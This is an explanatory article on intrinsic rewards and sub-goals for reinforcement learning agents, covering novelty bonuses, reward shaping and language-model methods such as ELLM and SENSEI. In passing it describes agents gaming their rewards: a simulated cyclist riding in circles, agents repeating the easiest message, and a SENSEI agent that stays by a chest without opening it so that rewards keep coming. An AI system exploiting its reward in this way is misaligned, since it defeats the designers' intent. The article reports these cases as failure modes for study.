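# Language models as sources of intrinsic rewards and sub-goals for reinforcement learning agents

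## Rewards, exploration bonuses and goals before language models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn a numerical reward. It works well when rewards are frequent, but when they are rare, the agent has almost nothing to learn from. Since 2022, researchers have addressed this problem by using language models to provide extra rewards during training or suggest intermediate goals. These methods grew out of older work on exploration and share its vocabulary and several of its weaknesses.

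In a simple example, an agent moves through a small grid with two rooms. The first room contains a key and a locked door to the second room, which contains a goal square. The *state* is the whole situation at one moment, including where the agent is, whether it has the key, and whether the door is open. At each step the agent takes an *action*, such as turning left or picking something up, and the state changes. The *policy* is the agent's learned rule for choosing actions from what it observes. The agent receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal square and 0 at every other step. This is an *extrinsic reward* because it comes from the task itself, and it is *sparse* because it is zero except after a rare event.

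Training adjusts the policy to raise the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards in one attempt (an *episode*), with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast a reward's value shrinks with delay. With $\gamma = 0.99$, reaching the goal is worth about 0.67 after 40 steps and about 0.55 after 60 steps, so the best policy takes the shortest route.

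### Why random exploration fails

An untrained agent acts more or less at random. If it has ten actions to choose from at each step and only one sequence of eight steps leads to the goal, a random attempt succeeds on average once in $10^8$ tries. At a thousand attempts a second, the first success takes about 28 hours on average. With twelve steps, it takes about 32 years. Until then, every attempt returns zero reward, so there is no basis for preferring one action to another.

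Real tasks are usually easier, because many different sequences of actions lead to the same result, but they are still hard. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with keys and locked doors, a random agent picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. The first level has 24 rooms.

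The usual remedy is a second reward that does not wait for the task to pay:

$$r_t = r^e_t + \beta\, r^i_t$$

Here $r^e_t$ is the extrinsic reward at step $t$, $r^i_t$ is an *intrinsic reward*, which guides exploration during training, and $\beta$ is the weight on the intrinsic reward. Researchers typically train the agent on the weighted sum and evaluate it only on the extrinsic reward.

An exploration bonus can make a large difference. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, placed an agent in a nine-room 3D maze with a reward only at the far end. The agent never found the goal in any trial with extrinsic reward alone, but typically learned to reach it every time when it also received a bonus for surprising observations. Results also depend on the bonus's weight, $\beta$. Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, got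 their best average on three hard Atari games with $\beta = 0.3$, and did worse with both 0.2 and 0.5.

### Two ways to pay for novelty

The most common intrinsic reward is a *novelty bonus*, which rewards the agent for reaching states unlike those seen before. In a grid small enough to list every state, the bonus can be based on visit counts, with a reward of $1/\sqrt{n}$ on the $n$-th visit to a state. When observations are images, almost none repeat exactly, so nearly every count stays at one. Random Network Distillation (RND) and Never Give Up (NGU) are two substitutes for the count.

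RND, the method of the first Burda paper, works like this:

1. Create a neural network with random weights and freeze it. This is the target. It turns any observation $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$.
2. Create a second network, the predictor $\hat f$, and train it to reproduce the target's output on the observations that the agent collects.
3. For each new observation, pay the squared error $\|\hat f(x) - f(x)\|^2$ as the bonus.

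The target's outputs are meaningless, but the bonus works as long as the predictor matches them well only on inputs resembling its training data. The error then starts high in an unfamiliar room and falls as the agent keeps returning. Burda and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor mostly on zeros, plus a varying number of examples of another digit. The more examples of that digit the training data included, the lower the predictor's error on new ones. A predictor that learned to copy the target on every possible input would eliminate the bonus everywhere, but ordinary training did not produce one in the digit test.

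The RND agent averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without an exploration bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. It found no rewards on Pitfall!, where they are even rarer.

RND's prediction error is only a proxy for a visit count. According to *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025), the rate at which the error shrinks is not well defined, since it depends on how the network happens to learn. Once the error has shrunk to almost nothing, it gives the agent no reason to return. The agent earns almost no bonus for entering a corridor it has crossed ten thousand times, even if unexplored rooms lie beyond it.

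NGU deals with this through a bonus that starts afresh in every episode:

1. Empty the memory when the episode begins.
2. At each step, convert the observation into an *embedding*, a list of numbers in which similar observations lie close together.
3. Find the $k$ nearest embeddings in memory and turn each distance $d$ into a similarity between 0 and 1, $K = \epsilon / (d^2/d_m^2 + \epsilon)$, where $d_m^2$ is a running average of squared neighbour distances and $\epsilon = 0.001$.
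4. Pay $1/(\sqrt{\sum K} + c)$, where $c$ is a small constant, and store the new embedding.

The sum of similarities acts as a soft count. If all ten neighbours are at an average distance, each similarity is about 0.001 and the bonus is roughly 10. If one of the ten is an exact match, its similarity is 1 and the bonus drops to roughly 1. The full NGU agent also multiplies this episodic bonus by a factor between one and five, derived from RND's error, so that places that are new over the agent's whole lifetime earn a larger bonus.

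The choice of embedding determines which states count as similar. NGU's embedding network is trained to predict the action taken between two consecutive observations. Details the agent cannot influence don't help with this prediction, so the embedding tends to leave them out. Otherwise, an agent on a busy street could collect bonuses by standing still while traffic passed. Badia and colleagues tested this in a maze whose walls changed colour at random on every step. Their agent explored branch by branch, while RND and a version of NGU with a random embedding did not, because moving back and forth between two squares kept producing "new" states. NGU was also the first method to score on Pitfall! without human demonstrations or hand-made features, with an average score of 8,400.

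### The noisy TV, and useless novelty in general

The flickering maze is related to the best-known failure of exploration bonuses, the *noisy TV*. Suppose the bonus is the error in predicting the next observation, and the agent finds a television showing static. The next frame is unpredictable, so the error never falls, and the agent gets the most reward by watching. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on curiosity in 1991. Burda and colleagues tested it by adding a television to the nine-room maze, along with an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently in long runs.

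RND removes part of the difficulty, because its target is a fixed function of the current observation and so it has no random outcome to predict. Noise can still distract it, presumably because every new pattern of static is a new input. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) gave an agent driving a simulated car an extra action that froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. The RND agent's coverage of the possible positions and speeds fell from 45.5% to 28.0%. With a curiosity bonus built on action-guessing features, the kind NGU uses, coverage fell much further, from 90.9% to 12.8%. Such features keep what the agent can influence, which here includes the noise, because the agent's own action switches it on.

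To address the noisy-TV problem, Hou and colleagues propose rewarding the agent for improving its predictions, so that static soon earns no reward. Their agent's coverage fell much less, from 76.5% to 67.0%. They still describe the noisy TV as an open problem, and *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) still uses it as a test case.

Even with a perfect noise filter, there would be the larger problem that most of what is new and learnable is also useless. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that tries every possible arrangement of the furniture in a house. The arrangements aren't random, but hardly any of them matter. RND agents behaved similarly in Montezuma's Revenge. Once they had collected the rewards they could get reliably, they started jumping back and forth over a moving skull, perhaps because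 such dangerous moments were rare in their experience.

The first level of the same game has four keys and six doors. Each key works once, and the last room lies behind two doors, so the agent has to leave two easier doors shut to save keys for them. RND's novelty bonus gave too little incentive to do this, and the agent found the strategy only occasionally.

Novelty bonuses probably look more effective in video games than they would elsewhere. In the large-scale study, curious agents trained with no extrinsic reward outscored a random agent in about 75% of the Atari games. Burda and colleagues suggest this is because designers lay games out so that a player who seeks new things also makes progress. An ordinary kitchen isn't designed that way. Human players also bring prior knowledge to a new game, such as that keys open doors and ladders are for climbing. Du and colleagues cite earlier experiments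 in which people explored much worse once a game no longer carried these meanings.

### Goals, and who supplies them

Goal-based intrinsic motivation pays the agent for reaching particular outcomes. In the two-room grid these might be "hold the key" or "open the door". Both are *sub-goals*, intermediate outcomes on the way to the task. The agent learns a *goal-conditioned policy* $\pi(a \mid o, g)$, which chooses an action $a$ from the observation $o$ and the goal $g$ together, so that one network can head for the key in one episode and for the door in another. The intrinsic reward for a step from $o$ to $o'$ is an average over goals:

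$$R_{int}(o,a,o') = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim \mathcal{G}}\left[R_{int}(o,a,o' \mid g)\right]$$

Someone has to supply two parts of this formula, the source of goals $\mathcal{G}$ and the test $R_{int}(\cdot \mid g)$ of whether the agent has reached $g$. Du and colleagues write that in most earlier systems, people defined both the range of possible goals and the tests by hand, with the real task in mind. The algorithm only chose which goal to practise next, for instance one of medium difficulty. Defining these by hand is easy in a grid with one key and one door, but in a world with hundreds of objects, a programmer would have to think of every worthwhile goal beforehand and write a test for it.

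Good goals must also be easier to learn than the task and bring the agent closer to completing it. When the task is to open a locked door, "hold the key" meets both conditions. "Stand in all four corners" is easy to learn but doesn't help the agent open the door.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy alone

Adding a reward can change what the agent ends up doing, even when the reward is meant to encourage progress. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies when it cannot. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides of the same title, illustrates the problem with an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting the reward on each lap.

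The solution is to give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and to pay only for differences:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode of $N$ steps, with each payment discounted as usual, the sum telescopes:

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots + \gamma^{N-1}\big(\gamma\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_{N-1})\big) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

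The middle terms cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving only the first and last. The agent cannot change $\Phi(s_0)$, because the episode starts in $s_0$. If the potential at the end of the episode is zero, the last term is also zero. The extra reward then shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

In the grid, let the potential be 1 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise. Picking up the key adds $\gamma$ to the reward. Dropping it a step later subtracts 1, which the discount reduces to $\gamma$, so the agent gains nothing by repeating this. A potential can also rise with each sub-goal reached, and the 1999 paper reports that such potentials can shorten learning substantially. Wiewiora (2003) proved that potential-based shaping produces the same learning updates as a suitable choice of the agent's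 initial value estimates, so a potential is a first guess at how good each state is. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also gives a converse: without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal.

Most bonuses lack this guarantee, because novelty depends on what the agent has already seen, and a potential over states does not record that. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) say in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* that all the intrinsic rewards they review, including RND, can change which policies are best. They measured the effect in DoorKey, a small grid world with a key, a locked door and a goal, where an episode lasts at most 640 steps. Their count bonus was $0.02/n$ for the $n$-th visit to a state within an episode. With $\gamma = 0.995$, the agent gains by delaying, because waiting one step lowers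 the discounted return by at most 0.005 of the final reward, while a second step on the same square adds 0.01.

| Reward in DoorKey ($\gamma = 0.995$) | Average steps per episode after training |
|---|---|
| Extrinsic only | 634.8 (never learned the task) |
| Plus count bonus | 60.5 |
| Plus count bonus, taken back ten steps later | 37.1 |

The last row shows a policy-preserving form, which subtracts each bonus ten steps after adding it, scaled up to cancel the discount. However, at $\gamma = 0.99$ the agent learned the task without any bonus and finished in about 36 steps. The policy-preserving form guarantees that the bonuses don't change which policy is best, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will find that policy. At $\gamma = 0.995$, the agent never learned the task with one variant that subtracted all the bonuses at the end of the episode.

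### Two kinds of language model

A text encoder, such as BERT, turns text into an embedding, which can be compared with other embeddings to measure how close two texts are in meaning. A text-generating model, such as GPT-3, writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations* (Tam, Roy and colleagues, 2022) used encoders to measure novelty in variants of RND and NGU. The ELLM method of Du and colleagues uses a generator to propose goals and an encoder to help test whether the agent reached them.

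## 2022: novelty measured through language embeddings

RND and NGU measure novelty with visual representations, which is a weakness in a 3D world. An agent that walks around a bed sees hundreds of different images of it, and a bonus computed on visual features may reward many of them. Tam and colleagues replaced those features with representations shaped by language and kept most of the rest of both algorithms. People describe what matters in a scene and leave out the rest. They would caption every frame of static on the noisy TV "a TV with no signal", so a bonus based on such captions should soon disappear.

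A *caption* is a short text describing what the agent sees or what has just happened. In this work, a program rather than a language model writes the captions from the simulator's internal state, producing sentences such as "You are holding a helicopter. You can see a bed." The pretrained models only turn captions or images into embeddings, and their weights stay frozen.

The policy receives the image and an instruction, and learns to process both from scratch. Training uses the captions and pretrained embeddings only to calculate the intrinsic reward, so the agent runs without them afterward.

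### Where the embeddings enter

BERT learned from text alone, while CLIP and ALM each pair a text encoder with an image encoder. Their developers trained the two encoders together on captioned real-world images, pulling the embeddings of each image and its caption together and pushing those of mismatched pairs apart. As a result, the image encoder tends to give similar embeddings to images that would have similar captions, even when it receives only the images.

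In Lang-NGU, a text encoder embeds the simulator's caption, and NGU's episodic memory compares these embeddings. If the agent turns its head and the caption stays the same, the new embedding matches a stored one and the bonus drops. LSE-NGU ("language-supervised embeddings") instead embeds the image itself, using the image encoder from CLIP or ALM. Tam and colleagues found it crucial to store a pretrained embedding only at every eighth step. This also saved computation, since the encoders are far larger than the policy network.

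They also simplified NGU, keeping only the bonus that resets each episode. Their baseline, Vis-NGU, has the same simplifications and uses NGU's original action-guessing features. The comparison is therefore a fair test of the representations, but it doesn't show how the full NGU agent would have performed.

The variants of RND change what the predictor has to predict:

- Network distillation (ND) swaps the random target network for a pretrained encoder. The predictor learns to reproduce the encoder's embedding of the image or caption.
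- Lang-RND keeps a random target, but both networks receive the caption instead of the image.
- Language distillation (LD) trains a small network to caption the image, and pays the agent when that network does badly.

LD's bonus is the negative log-probability that the captioning network gives to the simulator's caption:

$$r^i = -\log p(\text{caption} \mid \text{image})$$

A caption with probability 0.5 gives a reward of 0.69, and one with probability 0.001 gives 6.9. As the network learns to describe a kind of scene, the agent gets less reward for returning to it.

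### The shuffled-caption control

Captions might help because thousands of images share one caption, which leaves far fewer distinct states to explore. They might also help because they group images by meaning. Tam and colleagues tested these explanations separately in Playroom, a simulated house full of toys and furniture, where the agent has 46 actions for moving and handling objects.

Playroom has three kinds of task. In *lift*, the agent is in one room with three to five objects and must pick up the one named in the instruction; lifting any other object ends the episode with no reward. In *put*, it must place a named object on a bed or a tray. In *find*, the agent is in a house of three to five rooms and must locate a teddy bear or a rubber duck among many other objects, then pause in front of it.

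Comparing Lang-RND with ordinary RND on images tests the effect of coarseness. Neither contains any pretrained knowledge, but Lang-RND gives the same bonus to any two images with the same caption. Lang-RND learned the lift task 33% faster, and it had solved the put task by about the time ordinary RND began to make progress on it.

Testing meaning took a more elaborate control called S-LD, for shuffled language distillation. It rewards the same kind of captioning error as LD, but the captions are wrong in a controlled way:

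1. Run an agent trained with LD and record how often each caption occurs.
2. Pass each image through a fixed random network that outputs a single number.
3. Cut the number line into intervals, one per caption, so that each interval catches the same share of images as its caption did in step 1.
4. Label every image with the caption of its interval.

Suppose that "You can see a bed" labeled 5% of the LD agent's observations. After the shuffle, it still labels 5% of them, but these are now the observations for which a random network's output fell in a certain range, whether or not they show a bed. The captions and their frequencies are unchanged, but images are now grouped by visual similarity, as measured by the random network.

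S-LD beat ordinary RND on lift, the easiest task, which again suggests that coarse labels help. But it failed on put and find, where LD succeeded, so coarseness does not account for all of LD's benefit. An agent exploring by shuffled captions will not reliably register that a cup has moved from the floor to the tray, because both situations may have the same label, or labels that also cover unrelated scenes.

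The comparison is more tightly controlled on find, where S-LD used the same reward weight and learning rate as LD. On lift and put, S-LD had its own settings. Even on find, the S-LD control matches how often captions occur but not how hard they are to predict from an image, so some of the difference may come from how well the captioning network could learn each set of captions.

### Gains in Playroom and City

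Tam and colleagues report that the NGU variants with pretrained encoders improved sample efficiency (how little experience the agent needs to learn a task) by 50 to 70% on the lift and put tasks and by 18 to 38% on find, depending on the encoder. ND learned find 41% faster than RND. Nearly all the agents using language-shaped NGU learned to look at and hold objects within 40,000 training updates, while the baseline took at least 60,000 to do so as often. LSE-NGU did about as well as Lang-NGU in Playroom, even though it had no captions.

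City, the second environment, tests only exploration, with no task or extrinsic reward. It covers a square of 270 by 270 metres with shops, parks and apartment blocks, which are rearranged in every episode. The researchers divided the map into 1,024 bins, not all of them reachable, and counted how many the agent entered in an episode of 11,250 steps.

| What NGU's memory compares | Mean bins visited |
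|---|---|
| Nothing (random actions) | 60 |
| Action-guessing features (baseline) | 83 |
| Image features from ImageNet training | 111 |
| Image encoder trained on captions (CLIP, ALM) | 153 and 162 |
| Embedded captions (CLIP, ALM) | 225 and 241 |
| True coordinates, as continuous numbers | 346 |
| True coordinates, as map bins | 539 |

The bonus in the last row rewards almost exactly what the researchers measured, so its result is close to a ceiling for this method. Embedded captions reached a little under half of that, which is good considering that City's captions describe whatever the agent is looking at, such as a fire hydrant in a park, and do not identify a location. The agent has to keep moving to keep finding new descriptions.

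The ImageNet row is meant to separate the effect of language from that of pretraining in general. ImageNet is a collection of photographs labelled by the main object in each, so a network trained on it has learned from real pictures but not from sentences. The ImageNet network used here was about as large as the biggest caption-trained image encoders. In Playroom, its features helped somewhat on lift and put, where a single object matters, and hurt performance on find, where the agent faces cluttered rooms. Caption training therefore adds something that object labels do not. The control cannot rule out that this is partly due to the amount and variety of data, since caption collections are also much larger than ImageNet.

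Another possible explanation is that frozen features make a steadier bonus than features that change during training. To test this, Tam and colleagues froze the action-guessing network from a fully trained baseline agent and used it to train a new agent. The new agent learned no faster than the original baseline, and possibly more slowly.

Both environments suit the method because they contain everyday objects and buildings, which are common in the encoders' training data. Tam and colleagues expect the same encoders to work less well in Atari games. They also suspect that the gain on the find task was smaller because encoders of that time handled scenes with many objects poorly.

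### Messages from the game itself

Concurrent work by Mu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions*, used language from the environments and no pretrained language model. In MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes, the BabyAI add-on supplies a message whenever the agent completes one of 652 actions, such as going to the red door. MiniHack, a set of tasks built on the dungeon game NetHack, already prints messages during play. Every message is true, but few are useful. A MiniGrid task needs only 6 to 12 of the 652.

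L-NovelD, one of the two methods, extends an earlier bonus called NovelD, which pays for crossing from familiar states into unfamiliar ones. The language version adds a second payment of the same form for messages:

$$\max\big(N(\ell_t) - \alpha N(\ell_{t-1}),\, 0\big) \quad \text{if } \ell_t \text{ is new in this episode, otherwise } 0$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the message at step $t$, $N$ is its novelty as measured by RND, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The agent also keeps the original bonus for new states, because messages can be rare and it needs a reward to guide it from one to the next. It did worse with the message bonus alone.

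The other method, L-AMIGo, trains two networks together. A teacher picks a message as a goal, and a student, a goal-conditioned policy, earns a reward of 1 for reaching a state that produces it. The teacher earns 0.7 when the student takes more than a threshold number of steps to reach the goal, and loses 0.3 when the student finishes sooner or fails. After ten successes in a row, the threshold rises by one step, which pushes the teacher towards harder goals. In the original AMIGo, goals were grid coordinates. Since a goal like reaching the red door is impossible in a level without one, L-AMIGo's teacher also learns to predict which messages are achievable from the starting state.

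In one MiniGrid task, the teacher first set the goal of opening any door, then opening doors of particular colours, then picking up the key, and finally picking up the ball, which was the actual task. In a harder MiniHack task, where the agent must use a magic wand to kill a minotaur, the teacher for part of training set the student the goal of throwing stones at the minotaur, which doesn't work.

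Mu and colleagues ran every method five times on each of 13 tasks, and summarised the scores by the mean of the middle half of the runs:

| Task | AMIGo | L-AMIGo | NovelD | L-NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key corridor, small | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Key corridor, medium | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.89 |
| Key corridor, large | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Minotaur, hard | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
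| All 13 tasks | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.76 |

Overall, language raised AMIGo's score by 47% and NovelD's by 85%. NovelD's results show that language helps because the number of messages stays roughly constant as the corridor grows, while the number of states increases. With five runs, results on individual tasks remain considerably uncertain. For example, L-AMIGo's 95% confidence interval on the hard minotaur task is 0.00 to 0.90.

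One baseline gave agents a fixed reward for any message. These agents did worse than agents with no bonus because they kept triggering the easiest message, for instance by walking into the nearest wall. Descriptions helped exploration only when combined with a measure of novelty or difficulty.

Mu and colleagues also controlled for meaning by replacing each message with an arbitrary identifier, so that "go to the red door" became 1 and "go to the blue door" became 2. This keeps the grouping of states but removes any similarity between messages. L-NovelD did about as well with identifiers as with words. L-AMIGo did 32% better with words, presumably because a student that can already go to one door can more easily learn to follow a request to go to another. Together with the failure of S-LD, this suggests that the benefit comes mainly from which states share a description, and less from how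 the descriptions relate to one another. Lang-RND's results are consistent with this, since it gained from captions without pretrained knowledge of what the words mean.

### Embedding novelty since 2022

The 2022 methods needed either text from the environment or images similar to an encoder's training data. *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (2024) instead uses a language model to describe each state. A sentence encoder embeds the descriptions, and the agent learns skills that lead to states whose descriptions are far apart in the embedding space.

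*What You Think is What You See* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduced GLANCE, which rewards an agent when the next image differs from what it predicted in words, whereas LD rewards failing to put the current image into words. The agent is a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, and before each action it writes down what it expects to see next. A small network maps the model's internal representation of that prediction into the space of an image encoder, and the intrinsic reward is the squared distance between the result and the encoding of the image that actually follows. With sparse rewards, GLANCE raised a 3-billion-parameter model's success on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, from 0.61 to 0.74, and its average over five kinds of task from 0.76 to 0.80. The small network tended to fit the images too quickly, which ended the intrinsic reward early, so Li and colleagues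 reset its weights whenever its error stopped changing.

The clearest gains from embedding novelty have come in training language models to solve problems. In Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, the "state" is a whole answer to a maths or programming question, and its embedding $h$ is the average of the model's own internal activations over the answer. The bonus is

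$$h^\top \Big(\lambda I + \sum_j h_j h_j^\top\Big)^{-1} h$$

where the $h_j$ are the embeddings of earlier answers, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small constant. This is a version of the visit count for continuous embeddings. Take embeddings of length one and $\lambda = 1$. An answer identical to $n$ earlier ones, with no others in the sum, earns $1/(1+n)$, while an answer at right angles to all of them earns the full 1.

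Tuyls and colleagues first used the bonus to choose varied answers from a large pool, before any training. For a 14-billion-parameter model, this made the search for a correct answer over 50% more efficient on most tasks, measured by the number of answers that had to be checked. They then added the bonus to the reward for correct answers during reinforcement learning. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way was as likely to find a correct answer in 80 attempts as a model with standard training was in 256. The bonus also prevented a problem with standard training, which had reduced the variety of answers so much that, given many attempts, the model did worse than before training.

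*Venture* (Yardımcı, 2026) applied RND to a robot policy that contains a vision-language model. The predictor takes that model's output and the robot's position as input. Yardımcı fitted the predictor on tasks the policy could already solve, then tested whether it recognised unfamiliar ones. An episode from a task with no successes had a 0.82 to 0.84 probability of scoring as more novel than one from a solved task, where chance is 0.5. Within one pool of 90 tasks, a predictor that instead used the input to the policy's action-producing part could not tell the two apart (0.44 to 0.46). As in Playroom, the novelty signal was informative when it came from a representation shaped by language and images.

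The method detected novelty, but its bonus brought no gain on tasks that started at zero success in the first pair of training runs, one with the bonus and one without. These runs are preliminary, with a single random seed each. Yardımcı also cites results from another 2026 method, *Prompt Driven Exploration*. In those results, a novelty bonus used as a baseline reached 55.5% success on a set of simulated manipulation tasks, compared with 58.4% for adding random noise to the actions.

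### New, meaningful and still pointless

Du and colleagues used their furniture example to object to the two methods of 2022, which they cite by name. Language removes flicker, static and changes of viewpoint, but a house with twenty movable objects still allows many new descriptions. A chair on the bed, a chair in the bathtub and a lamp on the chair each have their own true description, and a bonus for new descriptions rewards all of them. The figures from Mu and colleagues are consistent with this objection. Agents that had solved the minotaur tasks had met about 60 different messages but needed only 5 to 10 of them to succeed.

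How much this objection matters depends on what else the agent is rewarded for. Except in City, the 2022 experiments included an extrinsic reward, so the bonus only had to keep the agent exploring until it first succeeded by chance. In Playroom, the task also involved handling objects, so many rearrangements that looked pointless were useful practice. The objection is strongest in *agent pretraining*, where the agent learns from intrinsic reward alone before it is given a task, so no extrinsic reward corrects a preference for pointless rearrangements.

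Answering it takes a second signal that separates interesting novelty from the rest. ELLM gets one by asking a language model for goals. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (2024) keeps an archive of discovered states and asks a large model which one is most promising to return to, and whether each new state is "interestingly new". The strongest example for agents that learn from images and low-level actions is Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025), in *SENSEI*, which combines a model's judgement with a measure of uncertainty:

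1. An agent explores with Plan2Explore, an older method that trains several predictors of what happens next and pays the agent where they disagree.
2. GPT-4, in versions from 2024, looks at pairs of images from this exploration and picks the more interesting one.
3. A *reward model*, a small network trained to imitate these judgements, learns to give any single image a score for interest.
4. A new agent explores for the sum of that score and the predictors' disagreement:

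$$r = r^{\text{interest}} + \beta\, r^{\text{disagreement}}$$

The weight $\beta$ is small while the agent is in an uninteresting situation and becomes large once the score is high compared with recent scores. In MiniHack, the threshold is the 90th percentile. The agent therefore first seeks out an interesting situation, such as standing near a key, and then tries unfamiliar actions there.

On a simulated desk with buttons, blocks, a ball and a drawer, the SENSEI agent handled most of the objects more often than agents using Plan2Explore or RND. The Plan2Explore agent mostly stretched the robot's arm, and the RND agent mostly waved it around the middle of the desk, hitting the buttons there. In two MiniHack tasks, agents that started with what a SENSEI agent had learned about the environment learned the task faster than agents that started from scratch or with what a Plan2Explore agent had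 learned.

In the desk experiment, people supplied some of the judgement about what was interesting. They told GPT-4 in the prompt that holding, pushing and stacking objects counted as interesting, and they used a hand-written rule to help select the image pairs. A version in which GPT-4 wrote its own description of what was interesting led to about as many interactions as the original prompt. GPT-4's judgements were noisy. It gave the same answer from two camera angles for about 70% of the pairs, and the researchers discarded the rest.

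Sancaktar and colleagues also removed the disagreement term, leaving interest as the only reward. In one MiniHack task, the agent has to find a key and use it to open a chest, which ends the episode. Without the disagreement term, the agent often carried the key to the chest and then stayed there without opening it. The reward model scored that situation highly at every step, and opening the chest would have ended the rewards.

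## Early 2023: how ELLM turns suggested goals into rewards

ELLM, short for "Exploring with LLMs", rewards an agent for doing things that a large language model (LLM) suggests. Du and colleagues took the goals from the LLM's answers and compared sentences where earlier systems used hand-written tests. The rewards don't depend on any particular task, so they suit agent pretraining.

The experiments used two simulated worlds. Crafter is a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights zombies. In Housekeep, a robot tidies a room by moving misplaced objects to where people normally keep them.

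Crafter originally had an all-purpose "do" action, which made the agent attack when it faced a zombie and eat when it faced a plant. Du and colleagues replaced it with combinations of verbs and nouns, raising the number of actions from 17 to 260. The change removed some built-in help, but it also made the game a favourable test for ELLM, since general knowledge is enough to rule out most of the new actions, such as drinking a skeleton.

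### What makes a goal worth suggesting

Du and colleagues wanted goals with three properties:

- **Diverse.** Nobody has told the agent what its later task will be. The more varied its goals, the better the chance that one of them resembles that task.
- **Sensible.** A goal should be possible in principle and something people might want. Chopping a tree is better than drinking one, and drinking water is better than walking into lava.
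- **Feasible in the current context.** The agent should try to chop a tree only when there is a tree in view.

An LLM can supply the first two from what it learned in training, without any information about the agent. The third depends on where the agent is and what it is carrying. Making a crafting table is a sensible goal in Crafter, but an agent without wood cannot do it. ELLM therefore includes a description of the agent's situation in every prompt.

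### One step of the algorithm

At each step of training, ELLM does the following:

1. Caption the scene. A program writes a short text listing what the agent sees, what it is carrying and whether it is, for example, hungry.
2. Prompt the LLM with this caption and collect its suggested goals.
3. Drop every goal that the agent has already reached in this episode.
4. Let the policy choose an action, and carry it out.
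5. Caption the transition, meaning what the agent has just done, in a few words such as "eat cow".
6. Compare this second caption with each remaining goal.
7. Pay a reward if the best match is close enough, and update the policy.

The comparison in step 6 uses SentenceBERT, a text encoder. Let $E$ be the encoder, $c$ the caption of the transition and $g$ a goal. Their *cosine similarity* is

$$\Delta(c, g) = \frac{E(c) \cdot E(g)}{\|E(c)\|\,\|E(g)\|}$$

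This is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. With $k$ goals on the list, ELLM takes the highest similarity and compares it with a threshold $T$:

$$\Delta^{\max} = \max_{i=1,\dots,k} \Delta(c, g_i), \qquad r^i = \begin{cases} \Delta^{\max} & \text{if } \Delta^{\max} > T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

ELLM replaces the general formula's average over goals with an average over the lists of goals that the LLM might write, and it counts only the best match on each list.

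An ordinary BERT model would be a poor choice for this comparison because it processes two sentences together, so every new pair needs a new run of the network. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, estimated that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences would take nearly 50 million runs, or about 65 hours. They retrained BERT on pairs of sentences labelled as agreeing, contradicting or neither, so that it could embed each sentence separately. The same search then took about five seconds.

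The retraining also improved the embeddings. Across seven sets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, the average rank correlation between cosine similarity and the ratings rose from 0.55 for averaged BERT embeddings to 0.75 for a SentenceBERT model of the same size. SentenceBERT can therefore recognise many paraphrases, but its errors could still produce many wrong rewards.

### A worked example

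The published Crafter prompt contains a sample scene with a plant, a tree and a skeleton, in which the agent is facing the skeleton. The suggested goals in the sample answer are to eat the plant, chop the tree and attack the skeleton. Suppose the agent has these goals and attacks the skeleton, and the caption reads "attacked the skeleton". The similarities below and the threshold of 0.9 are invented for illustration.

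| Goal | Similarity to the caption | Above 0.9? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack skeleton | 0.97 | Yes |
| Eat plant | 0.41 | No |
| Chop tree | 0.35 | No |

The agent receives 0.97. The other two similarities add nothing, because ELLM takes the maximum and not the sum.

Now suppose the agent attacks the skeleton again. The scene has hardly changed, so the LLM may well make the same three suggestions, but step 3 removes "attack skeleton" from the list. The best remaining match for the caption is 0.41, which is below the threshold, so the reward is 0. Without the filter, the agent would earn 0.97 for every attack. With the filter but no threshold, it would still earn 0.41 for each repeat. The filter starts empty in the next episode, much like the episodic memory in NGU, so the first attack earns a reward again. When Du and colleagues removed the filter, the agent kept repeating a few easy goals.

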